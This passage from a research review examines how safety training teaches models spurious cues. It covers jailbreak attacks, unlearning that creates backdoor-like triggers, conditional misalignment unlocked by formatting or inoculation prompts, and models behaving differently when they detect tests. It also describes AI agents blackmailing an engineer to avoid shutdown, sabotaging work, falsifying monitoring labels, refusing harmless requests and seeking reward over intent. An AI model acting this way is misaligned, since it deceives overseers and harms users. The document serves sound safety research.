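Liu and colleagues ran three automated attacks on 100 harmful requests to test whether their model had switched to some other shortcut. GCG optimises a string of tokens to add to the request, while PAIR and TAP use a language model to repeatedly rewrite the request. After reinforcement learning, the 7B model resisted an average of 92.7% of attacks without the repairs and 97.7% with them. After supervised fine-tuning, the figures were 82.7% and 91.7%.

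They argue that these attacks share no superficial features, so resisting all of them confirms that the model judges harmful intent rather than relying on secondary shortcuts. The results show that the repairs did not make the model easier to attack in these ways, but they don't rule out remaining shortcuts, because the model could rely on any cue that the attacks leave in place. PAIR and TAP also work in similar ways, and PAIR was part of the StrongReject test.

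The comparison models show that attack resistance is a poor measure of whether a model relies on shortcuts. RealSafe-R1, another safety-trained model, resisted 93.7% of the attacks but refused 69% of harmless requests. A model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning resisted nearly the same share of attacks but refused 94.67% of the matched harmless requests, which Liu and colleagues treat as direct evidence of a keyword shortcut.

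They are more cautious in their limitations, where they acknowledge that models may exploit positions, response styles or quirks of a dataset. Each repair works only on the kind of cue it was built for. The same is true of the component masking tested on guard models, which needed examples of the refusal cue. Li and colleagues note that removing shortcuts is theoretically impossible without some prior assumption about them.

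## Does unlearning avoid the shortcut?

Chen and colleagues propose unlearning, which, unlike the repairs for keywords and templates, needs no list of known cues. It suppresses a model's ability to produce harmful content without giving it refusals to imitate, so the model should have no refusal labels to associate with words such as "What" and "Share".

### Two unlearning objectives

Unlearning keeps the two-part objective of safety fine-tuning but changes the loss on unsafe data. Chen and colleagues adapted two methods from work on text-only models. Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) disrupts the model's internal states on harmful inputs:

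ℓ_u = average over x in D_u of ‖M_θ(x) − c · v‖²

Here x is a harmful query joined to a harmful answer, and M_θ(x) is the model's internal state at layers 4 to 6. The vector v is made of random numbers and scaled up by the constant c = 10. The loss reaches zero when every harmful input produces the same meaningless state, so the later layers have little information for producing an answer.

Negative preference optimisation (NPO) makes the unsafe data less probable than they were before training:

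ℓ_u = average over x in D_u of −(2/β) log σ(−β log(π_θ(x) / π_ref(x)))

The model in training gives the data probability π_θ(x), and a frozen copy from before training gives them π_ref(x). The logistic function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β, set to 0.6, controls how quickly the pressure fades. If r is the ratio of the two probabilities, the loss simplifies to (2/β) log(1 + r^β). It starts at about 2.3, when r is 1, and falls to about 0.2 once the data have become a hundred times less probable. Because the pressure fades, NPO is less likely to wreck the model than simply maximising the loss on unsafe data. (Chen and colleagues say that x contains only the harmful question in this method, which leaves it unclear exactly which output becomes less probable.)

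A second loss protects ordinary ability:

ℓ_r = ℓ_ft + α · ℓ_mu,r

The term ℓ_ft is the usual loss for imitating good answers to harmless queries, and α is 1. The term ℓ_mu,r depends on the method. For RMU, it is ‖M_θ(x) − M_ref(x)‖², which keeps the internal states for harmless inputs close to those of the frozen copy. For NPO, it is the unlearning loss with the inner minus sign removed, so minimising it makes harmless data more probable. Chen and colleagues added ℓ_ft because training with the unlearning terms alone was often unstable or made the model collapse.

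### Results on LLaVA-1.5

The table shows both methods on LLaVA-1.5-7B after unlearning with VLGuard.

| Method | Attack success, original wording | "What", one try | "What", three tries | False refusals, original wording | "Share", one change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 1.29% | 5.06% | 10.18% | 1.25% | 7.56% |
| NPO | 2.49% | 6.99% | 12.92% | 2.51% | 11.69% |

With RMU, changes in wording raised attack success from 1.29% to 10.18% over three tries, and false refusals from 1.25% to 7.56%. After mixed supervised fine-tuning on the same dataset, the same changes produced an attack success rate of 54.98% and a false refusal rate of 91.76%. The 13B model gave similar results.

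RMU's drawbacks were small. It lowered accuracy on four tests of ordinary image questions by 0.06 to 1.83 points, or 1.2 on average, while mixed fine-tuning did not lower it on average. RMU was also slightly less safe than mixed fine-tuning when the wording was unchanged. On MM-SafetyBench, for example, its attack success rate was 2.98%, compared with 0.60% for mixed fine-tuning.

### The label that remains

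The word "share" still made false refusals six times as common after RMU, although it had no effect on the untuned model. If unlearning left no label to associate with the word, "share" should have had no effect after RMU either.

The likely reason is that unlearning does use a label, since someone has to sort the examples into unsafe and retained data, and training treats the two sets in opposite ways. In VLGuard, "share" occurs only in the unsafe set, so a model can reduce the RMU loss by disrupting its internal state whenever a query begins with that word. The protective loss would penalise this only if harmless queries beginning with "share" appeared in the general training data that Chen and colleagues mixed in.

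Results with less unlearning data fit this explanation. With a random tenth of the safety data, "Share" raised RMU's false refusals only from 0.72% to 1.97%. The rate after the change was 4.28% with a quarter of the data and 8.01% with half, about the same as with all of it. The word's influence therefore seems to come from the unlearning data, although less training would weaken almost any effect. Using only a tenth of the data also weakened the protection, as attack success was 22.12% after the change to "What".

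### Off-topic answers instead of refusals

The unlearned models often avoid harmful answers by giving irrelevant ones instead of refusing. The RMU model gave irrelevant answers to 93.96% of harmful queries in their original wording and refused 4.75%, slightly fewer than the untuned model's 5.66%. The NPO model refused 51.09% and gave irrelevant answers to 46.42%. Its training included no refusals to imitate, so unlearning must have brought out a tendency to refuse that the model already had.

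An irrelevant answer withholds harmful help, but it doesn't indicate that the request was dangerous or even that the model declined it. The user may mistake the answer for a malfunction, or believe it. *Decoupling Knowledge Forgetting and Refusal Learning in MLLM Unlearning* (2026) makes a related criticism of the whole field, arguing that low accuracy on forgotten content doesn't show that a model recognises what it should decline.

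The scoring may also favour RMU. Chen and colleagues told the judge model to label an answer irrelevant if it was vague, poorly written or nonsensical, so a garbled answer with some harmful content could count as safe. RMU seems especially likely to produce such answers because it works by disrupting internal states.

A larger problem is that the false refusal rate counts only refusals. The RMU model responds to harmful queries with irrelevant text about 20 times as often as with a refusal. If "Share" makes it treat a harmless query as harmful, it should usually give an irrelevant answer, which this rate would miss. The 7.56% could therefore be a small part of the damage. The tests of ordinary accuracy don't rule this out, because their questions weren't rewritten to begin with "Share".

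A later study with one of the same authors, *Words Before Pixels* (Yao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), applied NPO to LLaVA-1.5-7B with VLGuard. It used a stricter measure, counting irrelevant answers to harmless prompts as well as refusals. It also reworded all the questions into a standard format, which should have made the opening words much less informative. Across different mixes of text, image and combined examples, the lowest rate of refused or irrelevant answers to harmless prompts was 16.8%. The mix that best suppressed unsafe answers had a higher rate. Some of these failures may be ordinary mistakes by LLaVA, but 16.8% is far above the 2.51% that Chen and colleagues reported for NPO when they counted refusals alone.

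Results were much better when Yao and colleagues replaced only some of the images with text descriptions. A combined score for unlearning and usefulness was 0.524 when they kept every image, 0.575 when they replaced every image, and 0.847 when they replaced only the images that put the most pressure on the model's visual processing.

### Forgotten words as triggers

Unlearning can also create new cues. Dang, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations*, compare it to a backdoor attack, in which someone plants training examples so that a chosen trigger changes the model's behaviour. They argue that unlearning creates such triggers by accident. It trains the model to respond to the forgotten texts with a disrupted internal state, so words from those texts can cause the same disruption when they appear in unrelated questions.

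To test this, they made text-only models unlearn documents on hazardous biology and cybersecurity, with Wikipedia text as the retained data. They then took multiple-choice questions from MMLU and replaced one wrong option with "SARS-CoV-2", a common term in the forgotten biology papers. An anatomy question about a damaged facial nerve, for instance, might include the virus as an option. The correct option stayed the same and the new one was absurd, so the question should have become easier, if anything.

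The table shows accuracy for Zephyr-7B, and random guessing would score about 25%. Besides RMU and NPO, it includes DPO, a preference method that trains the model to prefer replies such as "I don't know". KL and MSE are two ways of keeping the model's predictions on retained text close to the original ones.

| Training | Ordinary questions | With a forgotten word | With a forgotten word, after the remedy |
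|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 58.4% | 59.8% | – |
| RMU | 56.8% | 47.3% | 52.3% |
| NPO, KL | 55.8% | 29.4% | 48.0% |
| NPO, MSE | 56.2% | 43.2% | 46.3% |
| DPO, KL | 53.7% | 40.8% | 47.1% |
| DPO, MSE | 53.5% | 24.9% | 56.0% |

Putting one word from the forgotten texts into the questions cut RMU's accuracy by 9.5 points and reduced that of NPO with KL almost to chance, while the untuned model's accuracy rose slightly. The word is a shortcut cue because it marked the texts to be forgotten but doesn't make an anatomy question hazardous.

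An odd option might confuse a weakened model regardless of where the option came from. Dang and colleagues partly addressed this by inserting two-word phrases from the forgotten documents, some more typical of their document than others. The more typical phrases did more damage, which suggests that the association with the forgotten material matters.

Comparing NPO with DPO helps test the idea that removing refusal labels removes the shortcut, because the two methods are closely related but only DPO trains on a preferred refusal. With KL, the forgotten word lowered scores by 26.4 points for NPO and 12.9 for DPO. With MSE, it lowered them by 13.0 points for NPO and 28.6 for DPO. Leaving out the refusals therefore didn't consistently make the models less sensitive to the word. The researchers tuned the strength of the protective term separately for each method, so the exact differences mean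 little.

Their remedy is random noise augmentation. When training on harmless text, they add a small random vector to the frozen model's internal state at a single layer and train the new model to match the result. This is meant to make the new model less sensitive to small disturbances, including the one a forgotten word causes. Developers don't have to know which words act as triggers.

The remedy helped all five unlearned models in the table and barely changed their accuracy on ordinary questions, but most recovered only part of what they had lost. In their theoretical analysis, Dang and colleagues say the noise cancels a forgotten word's effect "with high probability", but by the formula they derive, that probability can't exceed one half. The repaired models also relearned the forgotten material faster than the unrepaired ones when the researchers trained them on it again.

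### Further training can restore what a model forgot

Fast relearning matters because developers often retrain a finished model for a new product, and anyone can retrain a model whose weights are public. Several studies from 2026 found that unlearned abilities return easily. In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026), modest further training of Llama-3.1-8B restored about 27 percentage points of accuracy that RMU had removed. Some other models regained little accuracy, but only because unlearning had ruined their general abilities.

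*Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026) reports that none of the methods it tested, including RMU and its own, withstood further training on related documents. A company that keeps control of the weights can reapply the unlearning update with little compute after each round of training, but that doesn't help once the weights are public.

One explanation is that unlearning mostly alters the dominant components of a model's internal states, which further training quickly restores (*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, 2026). Unlearning lasted longer with a method that works on the minor components. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) describes a method that resists relearning better than NPO, but not as well as retraining a model without the unwanted data.

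The evidence for vision-language models comes from tests on faces rather than harmful requests. Lin, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *On the Robustness of Machine Unlearning for Vision-Language Models*, made Qwen2.5-VL-3B forget three of ten celebrities. For most unlearning methods, retraining on pictures of the forgotten people restored the model's ability to name them, while retraining on unrelated pictures did not.

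RMU and NPO were unselective in this test even before any retraining. After NPO, the model failed to name the people it was meant to forget 99.67% of the time, but it also named only 4.71% of the faces it was meant to remember, down from 81.14%. After RMU, it failed to name the people it was meant to forget 54% of the time, and adding a vague description of the person to the prompt cut this to 20.67%. Chen and colleagues' extra fine-tuning term may be one reason their models kept more of their ordinary ability. A method that changed only the part of the model that processes images did far better. With this method, the model failed to name the people it was meant to forget 99.67% of the time and named 99.14% of the faces it was meant to remember, and descriptions in the prompt did not affect its forgetting.

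### Unlearning a sentence pattern instead of a fact

Relearning experiments can also show what a model learned to suppress. Yoon, Hong and colleagues (*Rethinking Benign Relearning*, 2026) used 4,000 questions and answers about 200 invented authors. They made Llama-2-7B forget ten of the authors, then trained it further on one of two harmless sets. The first set contained other questions about the same people, such as where they were born. The second contained questions about the full names of different people, in the same sentence form as the forgotten questions.

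The second set brought the forgotten names back much more effectively. After 50 steps of one unlearning method, training on questions about the same people restored no names, while training on questions in the same form restored names after a few updates. During unlearning, the model had suppressed the stock phrase "The full name of the author is" more than the names that followed it. Because the forgotten answers shared this phrase, suppressing it was an easy way to reduce the loss, and restoring it made the model produce the names again.

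This is a shortcut in unlearning itself, and it involved no refusals. Yoon and colleagues weakened it by having GPT-4o rewrite the questions to be forgotten in many forms before unlearning. After 50 unlearning steps on the rewritten questions, the names did not return during further training. The model also remembered more about the authors it was meant to retain, with an average score of 0.31 instead of 0.16.

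Training the model to refuse the questions gave even less durable results than unlearning, so these findings don't support returning to stock refusals. They suggest that varied wording matters for both methods. Chen and colleagues didn't vary the openings of VLGuard's harmful queries before unlearning them, and doing so might reduce the influence that "Share" still had.

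## Do large models and broader training escape the problem?

Most controlled experiments on safety shortcuts have used open models with at most 13 billion parameters and a single safety dataset. Leading commercial models are much larger, and their developers combine many kinds of training data, so an imbalance in the opening words of one dataset should matter less. Outsiders can't inspect this training, but they can fine-tune some commercial models on their own data and test others for behaviour that depends on irrelevant features.

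### Bad behaviour that needs a cue

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which are well behind today's best models but far more capable than LLaVA-1.5. Betley and others had discovered in 2025 that a model trained only to write insecure code, without warning the user, may also begin to praise Nazis, lie about facts and give dangerous medical advice. This is known as emergent misalignment. Adding harmless data to the training seems to prevent it, and Dubiński and colleagues tested whether the added data removes the bad behaviour or only hides it.

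They mixed the insecure code with ordinary chat requests answered by GPT-4.1. They asked each fine-tuned model eight open questions unrelated to programming, such as "How do I make a quick buck?", 100 times each, and had GPT-4o judge the answers. In a second round, they asked the same questions but added a system prompt that told the model to fill in a template and format its answer as a Python string.

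| Model | Share of insecure code in training | Misaligned answers, plain questions | Misaligned answers, code-like format |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20% | under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 90% | under 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20% | under 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | under 2.1% | 43.3% |

A GPT-4o model trained on data that was nine-tenths insecure code gave almost no misaligned answers to the plain questions, but a quarter of its answers were misaligned when the prompt asked for code-like formatting. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers in that format, so the format alone doesn't cause them. Dubiński and colleagues call this conditional misalignment: bad behaviour that appears only when a prompt resembles the context of the bad training examples.

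Diluting the insecure code had surprisingly little effect. Cutting its share of the training data from 90% to 20% lowered GPT-4o's rate of misaligned answers in the code-like format by less than three percentage points, and some misalignment remained when the share was 5%. On some questions, the rate was higher at intermediate shares than at high ones, and repeated training runs suggest this is unlikely to be due to chance.

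Dubiński and colleagues suggest that a model can reduce its training loss by changing its behaviour either everywhere or only in contexts with particular features. Good chat data penalise the first change but barely penalise the second, because their format and subject matter differ so much from those of the insecure code. Matched harmless requests are meant to fill the same gap in safety training. Mixing in secure code written for the same kinds of prompt would better test whether dilution can work.

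### Poisonous fish recipes

A second experiment used good and bad examples of the same general form. The researchers generated recipes for 3,000 fish dishes, each with a poisonous ingredient, and 3,000 other dishes that were safe to eat. They trained GPT-4o on a mix in which 20% of the recipes were poisonous. The resulting model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions and did as well as the original GPT-4o on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions.

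They also gave the questions a maritime theme. The model gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time when the user was bored on a fishing trip, but never when the user was bored on a road trip. The rate was 4.3% when the user asked how to make a quick buck "in the maritime industry", and 1.4% when the question was about inviting historical figures to a seafood dinner.

These rates are much lower than those for insecure code, but the cue is more abstract. No single word appears in all three questions, so the model must have responded to the theme. The behaviour also spread well beyond the recipes in the training examples, to advice on boredom. If the model had learned only to poison fish dishes, it would not have given harmful advice about a fishing trip. It seems to have learned a general tendency to behave badly, which the theme triggered.

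### Training on good data afterwards

Developers often add safety training at the end, so Dubiński and colleagues also trained models on insecure code and then on harmless chat data. After 10,000 harmless examples, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time in the code-like format, about ten times as often as on the plain questions. That is about ten of 2,400 answers (eight questions, with 100 answers to each in each of three training runs), and all of them were to the same two questions.

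Later training on good data left a tiny fraction of the misalignment that remained after mixing. This is the researchers' weakest evidence for a hidden problem, and it is encouraging for developers. But the test used a format the researchers knew to be relevant. A developer who didn't know the data contained insecure code would have little reason to ask for life advice as a Python string.

The same problem can be larger in realistic training. Dubiński and colleagues cite work by MacDiarmid and others at Anthropic (2025) on a model that had learned to cheat at its training tasks. Safety training on chat-like prompts removed the resulting misalignment from chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained in some tests where the model acted as an agent. The results don't show whether this was conditional misalignment or whether safe behaviour failed to extend to a new kind of task.

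*Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (Engels and Nanda, 2026) reports that deleting bad examples, rather than diluting them, often works badly for Google's Gemini. Two of the traits it studied, confusion about the date and blackmail in a contrived scenario, came largely from the "teacher" model that wrote the training responses. For some small sets of prompts, having a different teacher write the responses removed both traits, while dropping the prompts did not. Replacing examples may work better because it gives the model evidence against the trait, whereas deletion only removes some of the evidence for it. Engels and Nanda don't know which features of the remaining data pass the traits on.

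### Inoculation prompts can become triggers

Inoculation prompting deliberately ties bad behaviour to a cue. When training a model on examples of bad behaviour, developers add an instruction that requests or excuses it, such as "You are a malicious, evil assistant", and they leave the instruction out when people use the model. They hope the model will associate the bad behaviour with the instruction and behave normally without it.

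Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with this instruction. The resulting model behaved well on the standard test, but harmless system prompts could bring the misalignment back, including one that described the model as a direct, honest assistant. The same prompts did not cause misalignment in the original GPT-4.1 or in a version trained on secure code.

The clearest evidence that wording matters more than meaning comes from an experiment with a hidden persona. The training data included 90 questions and answers in a distinctive format, with answers that matched Hitler's biography, such as Wagner for the favourite composer. Without inoculation, models asked for their name in that format said they were Hitler 31% of the time. The researchers then inoculated ten models by training them with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". With no system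 prompt, four of the ten never claimed to be Hitler and three did so at most 1% of the time. Inoculation failed outright in one model, which the researchers excluded from the later tests.

Restoring the instruction raised the rate to nearly 100%, far above the rate without inoculation. The prompt "Never adopt any unexpected characters" also brought the persona back at substantial rates, as did unrelated prompts that shared only a few words with the original. A model that followed the meaning of its instructions would have avoided the persona when told never to adopt one.

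The effect varied widely between training runs that differed only in their random seed. With "When roleplaying, be funny!", some models never claimed to be Hitler and others did so 90% of the time. Broader misalignment rose much less, from 6% without a system prompt to 13% with the inoculation prompt. A different inoculation prompt suppressed the persona in every run, and only very similar wording brought it back. It's therefore hard to predict how widely a given inoculation prompt will act as a trigger.

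An excuse can become a cue even when its wording varies. In one dataset, users gave legitimate reasons for wanting insecure code, such as teaching a class, and worded them in many ways. GPT-4.1 models trained on it showed almost no misalignment on the standard questions, but their misalignment rate was 7.1% when the question came with a similar educational note. GPT-4o's rate with the note was only 0.3%, so the result does not hold for both models.

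*Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* raises a related objection to how researchers measure the technique. The instruction is present in training but absent in testing, so some of the apparent benefit may come from the change of prompt itself. The size of this share seems to depend heavily on the set-up. Rewording the instruction during training sometimes recovered good traits that inoculation had suppressed, but often also weakened the suppression of bad ones. Inoculation may therefore work partly because the cue is easy for the model to learn.

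### What weakens the triggers

Anthropic has used inoculation prompting in training its Claude models, and MacDiarmid and colleagues reported that it cut emergent misalignment by 75 to 90%. Their training differed from most of Dubiński's experiments in two ways that might matter. The model learned from its own responses, and it reasoned before answering.

To test the first difference, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give obviously wrong answers to trivia questions, under an instruction to do so. When tested with the exact instruction, the model gave misaligned answers to the eight standard questions 11.6% of the time after training on its own responses, compared with 21.6% after training on another model's. With an instruction of the opposite meaning, the model trained on its own responses gave no misaligned answers. Training on a model's own responses substantially helped DeepSeek-V3.1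 but not Qwen3-32B.

Adding written reasoning to the training data also reduced misalignment, but most of the improvement came from something other than the content of the reasoning, possibly the tags around it. When DeepSeek-V3.1 learned from another model's answers alone, its misalignment under the exact instruction was 18.4%. This fell to 3.1% when the data included the other model's reasoning, and to 6.3% when the reasoning was deleted and only the empty tags were left.

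None of these experiments used reinforcement learning, so they only approximate how companies train models. But they show that a large model can learn such a cue from ordinary fine-tuning and still pass a standard test.

### Formatting and phrasing in frontier models

Dubiński's team put the cues into the data deliberately, while Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Chunky Post-Training*, looked for cues that developers had introduced by accident. Companies assemble training data from separate collections, or chunks, each meant to teach one behaviour. If the coding examples happen to use formal language, for instance, a model may learn to respond to formal language with code.

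Claude Haiku 4.5, when asked "Is 5+8=13?", replied that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 5+8=13. It could evidently do the sum, but something about the question made it contradict the user. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused a routine programming request involving invoices and vouchers, warning that it might give unauthorised access to financial data.

To find such failures systematically, Murray and colleagues built an automated search called SURF. It starts with a description of the failure to look for and a list of prompt attributes, such as "the query is in Russian". One model writes prompts that combine up to five attributes, the target model answers, and a judge scores each answer from 0 to 100 for how badly it fails. The search then weights attribute a by

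w(a) = Σ s_j · 1[a ∈ A_j]

where s_j is the score of a stored prompt j and A_j is the set of attributes used to write it. The bracketed term is 1 if the prompt used the attribute and 0 otherwise. Attributes that often lead to bad failures gain weight, so later rounds use them more. A typical round tries 360 prompts, and a search lasts up to 20 rounds.

The table shows the share of 75 final prompts per search that produced the failure.

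| Model | Refusing a harmless request | Wrongly contradicting the user | Ignoring the user's other needs | Needless code | Needless mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 52% | 12% | 28% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 39% | 91% | 15% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1% | 9% | 39% | 32% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 100% | 23% | 63% | 0% | 4% |
| Gemini 3 | 13% | 12% | 88% | 12% | 8% |
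| Grok 4.1 mini | 100% | 13% | 60% | 4% | 24% |
| Tülu 3 | 97% | 85% | 100% | 47% | 13% |

A figure of 100% means that the search ended with 75 harmless requests that the model refused, after discarding thousands of less successful prompts. It is a poor guide to how often a typical user would meet such a refusal. A low figure could mean that the search did badly, rather than that the model has no such failures.

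Size seems to help with some failures. Within the Claude family, the search easily found wrongful refusals in Haiku and Sonnet but almost none in Opus, the largest of the three models. Wrongful contradictions also became rarer from Haiku to Sonnet to Opus. But Opus produced needless code slightly more often than Haiku and ignored users' other needs three times as often. The models may also differ in their training data, so size may not explain the improvements.

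The failures didn't depend on exact phrasing. Murray and colleagues reworded each of the top 45 prompts from a search in 20 ways and sampled 100 responses to each version. Average failure rates were generally in the tens of percent, only slightly below those for the original wording. If irrelevant cues cause these failures, most of those cues must be something broader than a single word, such as a topic, tone or format. This makes them harder to remove than VLGuard's opening words.

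The cause is less certain than the behaviour because the commercial models' training data are secret. A refusal to discuss invoices could come from a shortcut or from poor judgement about financial risk. Tülu 3 is more informative because its developers published its training data. Murray and colleagues traced many of its failures to specific patterns in the fine-tuning data and tested the cause by changing the data. Later reinforcement learning did not reliably remove these patterns from the model's behaviour.

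They also point out that in image classification a photograph either contains a cow or doesn't, but training examples for refusal rarely define exactly which requests call for one. More data may leave this boundary just as vague.

Sentence structure can have a similar effect on safety. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025) describes models that associate particular sentence patterns with particular topics, and reports signs of this in GPT-4o and Llama-4-Maverick. The researchers used these associations to get past refusals in GPT-4o and an open 7B model. The effect of phrasing on refusals therefore isn't confined to small models, though GPT-4o is now an old model.

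### Prompts that look like tests

Safety tests have recognisable features, such as invented companies, suspiciously convenient temptations and tools that return inconsistent results. If a model behaves well only when it detects these features, its test scores will overstate how safe it is. The features would then act as a spurious cue, much like an opening word in VLGuard.

By contrast, OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* compares how often models respect warnings in real use and in similar tests. Models that often engaged in "metagaming", or reasoning about what a test is for and how it will be scored, respected warnings more often in real use than in tests. OpenAI found this somewhat surprising, since people usually expect a model to behave better when it knows it is being tested. The tests still had some value, because models that scored better on them also tended to behave better in real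 use.

A possible explanation is that these models misjudge what the test rewards. In an earlier account of metagaming, OpenAI describes how a model can recognise an alignment test but conclude that it rewards following every instruction. The model would then follow a dangerous instruction it was supposed to reject. OpenAI's more recent experiments also suggest that the model's beliefs about the purpose of a test help explain the gap between tests and real use.

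This looks more like reasoned inference than a learned shortcut. A simple association between test-like prompts and caution should always make the model more cautious, whereas an inference can make it more or less cautious, depending on the purpose it infers for the test. But the model may still recognise tests from superficial cues and then reason about how to respond. Its written reasoning also doesn't prove what caused its answer.

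Developers could break a simple association by making harmless prompts look like tests, just as matched requests break the link between a keyword and refusal. That would help much less if the model infers a prompt's purpose, because it could use any other clue. OpenAI notes that newer models recognise artificial environments that seemed realistic to older ones, and can do so even when the simulations are based on real conversations.

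### Teaching reasons instead of examples

The most hopeful evidence comes from Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why*, in which Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) set out to stop Claude from misbehaving in fictional scenarios where it acts as an agent. In one, the model learns that an engineer is about to shut it down, and it has the chance to blackmail him. Claude 4's safety training had consisted almost entirely of chats without tools, and the researchers believe this made it fall back on expectations from pretraining, such as how an AI behaves in science fiction.

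That is mainly a failure of safe behaviour to extend to a new kind of task, but a spurious cue also contributed. In a scenario about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the prompt gave it a randomly chosen name instead of "Claude", even though the name has no bearing on whether sabotage is wrong. Safety training had apparently tied some of the good behaviour to a character called Claude.

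Kutasov and colleagues first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 scenarios that resembled the test, keeping only responses in which the model did not misbehave. They then trained it on responses that also discussed the ethics of the situation. Finally, they used chats in which a user asks for advice about a dilemma. These chats are quite unlike the test, because the model takes no action and has nothing at stake. The table shows the average rate of misbehaviour in three scenarios, involving blackmail, sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

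| Training data | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|
| No extra training | 22% |
| Test-like scenarios, good behaviour only (30 million tokens) | 15% |
| Test-like scenarios, with ethical reasoning (30 million tokens) | 3% |
| Test-like scenarios, with ethical reasoning (85 million tokens) | about 1% |
| Advice to users, with ethical reasoning (3 million tokens) | about 1% |
| Advice to users, without the final rewriting of responses | 19% |

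Training on examples of good behaviour alone had little effect, even though the training scenarios closely resembled the test. Adding reasons to the examples cut misbehaviour to 3%. The advice data worked as well as the largest test-like dataset but used about a twenty-eighth as much text.

A model that scores low on the test may still misbehave elsewhere, so Kutasov and colleagues also ran a broader automated assessment of Claude's behaviour. The model trained on advice had the best overall score for misaligned behaviour, while training on test-like scenarios had not reduced misbehaviour on measures outside the test. Released models showed a similar pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose training included test-like scenarios, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, whose training didn't include them. The two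 models differ in many other ways, so the controlled experiment is better evidence.

To produce the advice data, Claude wrote a response and then rewrote it to fit the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should think and behave. Without the rewriting, misbehaviour was 19% (last row of the table), hardly better than with no extra training. So unfamiliar prompts were not enough, and most of the improvement came from the quality of the responses. The rewritten responses may differ from the drafts in more than their reasons, for example in tone or in the behaviour they recommend, and the experiment doesn't separate the effects of these differences.

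Training on reasons may help because a model can't easily produce them from a cue alone, as it can a stock refusal. Explanations did not help Ding and colleagues' vision-language models, but those explanations were short and came from a small safety dataset, whereas Anthropic's responses worked through an ethical problem at length.

In another set of experiments, training on documents about the constitution, together with stories about well-behaved AIs, also generalised. It cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although none of the stories specifically targeted blackmail and many were about ordinary difficult conversations. The improvement persisted through later reinforcement learning on harmlessness.

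Even after training on the constitution, models answered "what does Claude think" differently from "what do you think". Claude Opus 4.5 had the same gap, and adding high-quality chat examples did not close it. At least in its answers about its beliefs, the model had not fully connected the principles to itself.

Kutasov and colleagues are cautious about how far the improvement extends. Their experiments covered a limited set of scenarios and mainly used small and medium-sized Claude models. In July 2026, Anthropic published four case studies in which frontier models from several developers sabotaged code, assisted fraud, falsified labels used to monitor AI and coached whistleblowers. The case studies don't measure how common such behaviour is, but they show that it still occurred in frontier models.

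### Varied training can favour reward-seeking

Kutasov and colleagues also found that varied training helps. They added tool definitions and more complex system prompts to chat environments for reinforcement learning, while leaving the users' harmful requests unchanged. Although the tools were never useful for the task, models trained on a mix that included these environments improved slightly but significantly faster on the agent scenarios. A plausible reason is that the absence of tools had been a cue for safe behaviour, and the additions made that cue unreliable.

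Training in more varied environments weakens a model's reliance on cues that work only in some of them, but it can also strengthen a bad strategy that works in all of them. The most discussed candidate for such a strategy is reward-seeking, in which a model tries to work out what its grader will reward and does that, whether or not users or developers want it. Such a model would behave well wherever the grader rewarded good behaviour, so many ordinary tests would not distinguish it from a model that behaves as intended.

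*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) explains how reinforcement learning can spread a trait that the reward doesn't mention. It borrows the Price equation from evolutionary biology, which in its simplest form is

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)

Here z measures how strongly a response has the trait, and z̄ is its average over the model's responses. The factor by which training multiplies each response's probability is w, scaled so that its average is one. Suppose half of a model's responses open with an apology, and training multiplies their probability by 1.1 and that of the others by 0.9. The share with an apology then rises from 50% to 55%, whether or not the apology itself earned reward. In the paper's toy model, traits that correlated positively with reward became more common, and those that correlated negatively became rarer. A trait that none of the model's responses displayed could not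 change.

*Physics of RL* uses another toy model to argue that more diverse reinforcement learning makes reward-seeking more likely, because a narrow trait correlates with reward in only a few environments. In this model, even if reward-seeking is very rare at the start, enough diversity can make it dominate by the end of training. Each tenfold drop in its starting probability multiplies the diversity needed by a roughly constant factor.

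In an invented example, a model starts out a hundred times as likely to use a narrow shortcut as to seek reward, and each of ten training rounds doubles the weight of any strategy that earns the reward. In a single environment, both strategies work every time, so the shortcut remains a hundred times as likely. With one round in each of ten environments that have different shortcuts, each shortcut doubles once while reward-seeking doubles ten times, a factor of 1,024. Reward-seeking ends up about five times as likely as the shortcut in any given environment.

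Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, develops a formal framework to measure such pressures. It likewise predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward.

The same calculation applies to good strategies. Judging whether a request is harmful also works across environments if the rewards are accurate, and after pretraining and training on reasons, this strategy may start out much more common than reward-seeking. Varied training would then favour it too. However, reward-seeking earns more where the grader makes mistakes. On this view, varied training is safest when developers also find and fix the flaws in their rewards. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* found that models often learn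 to exploit such flaws without being instructed to, including in a game where the flaw was that compliance depended on context.

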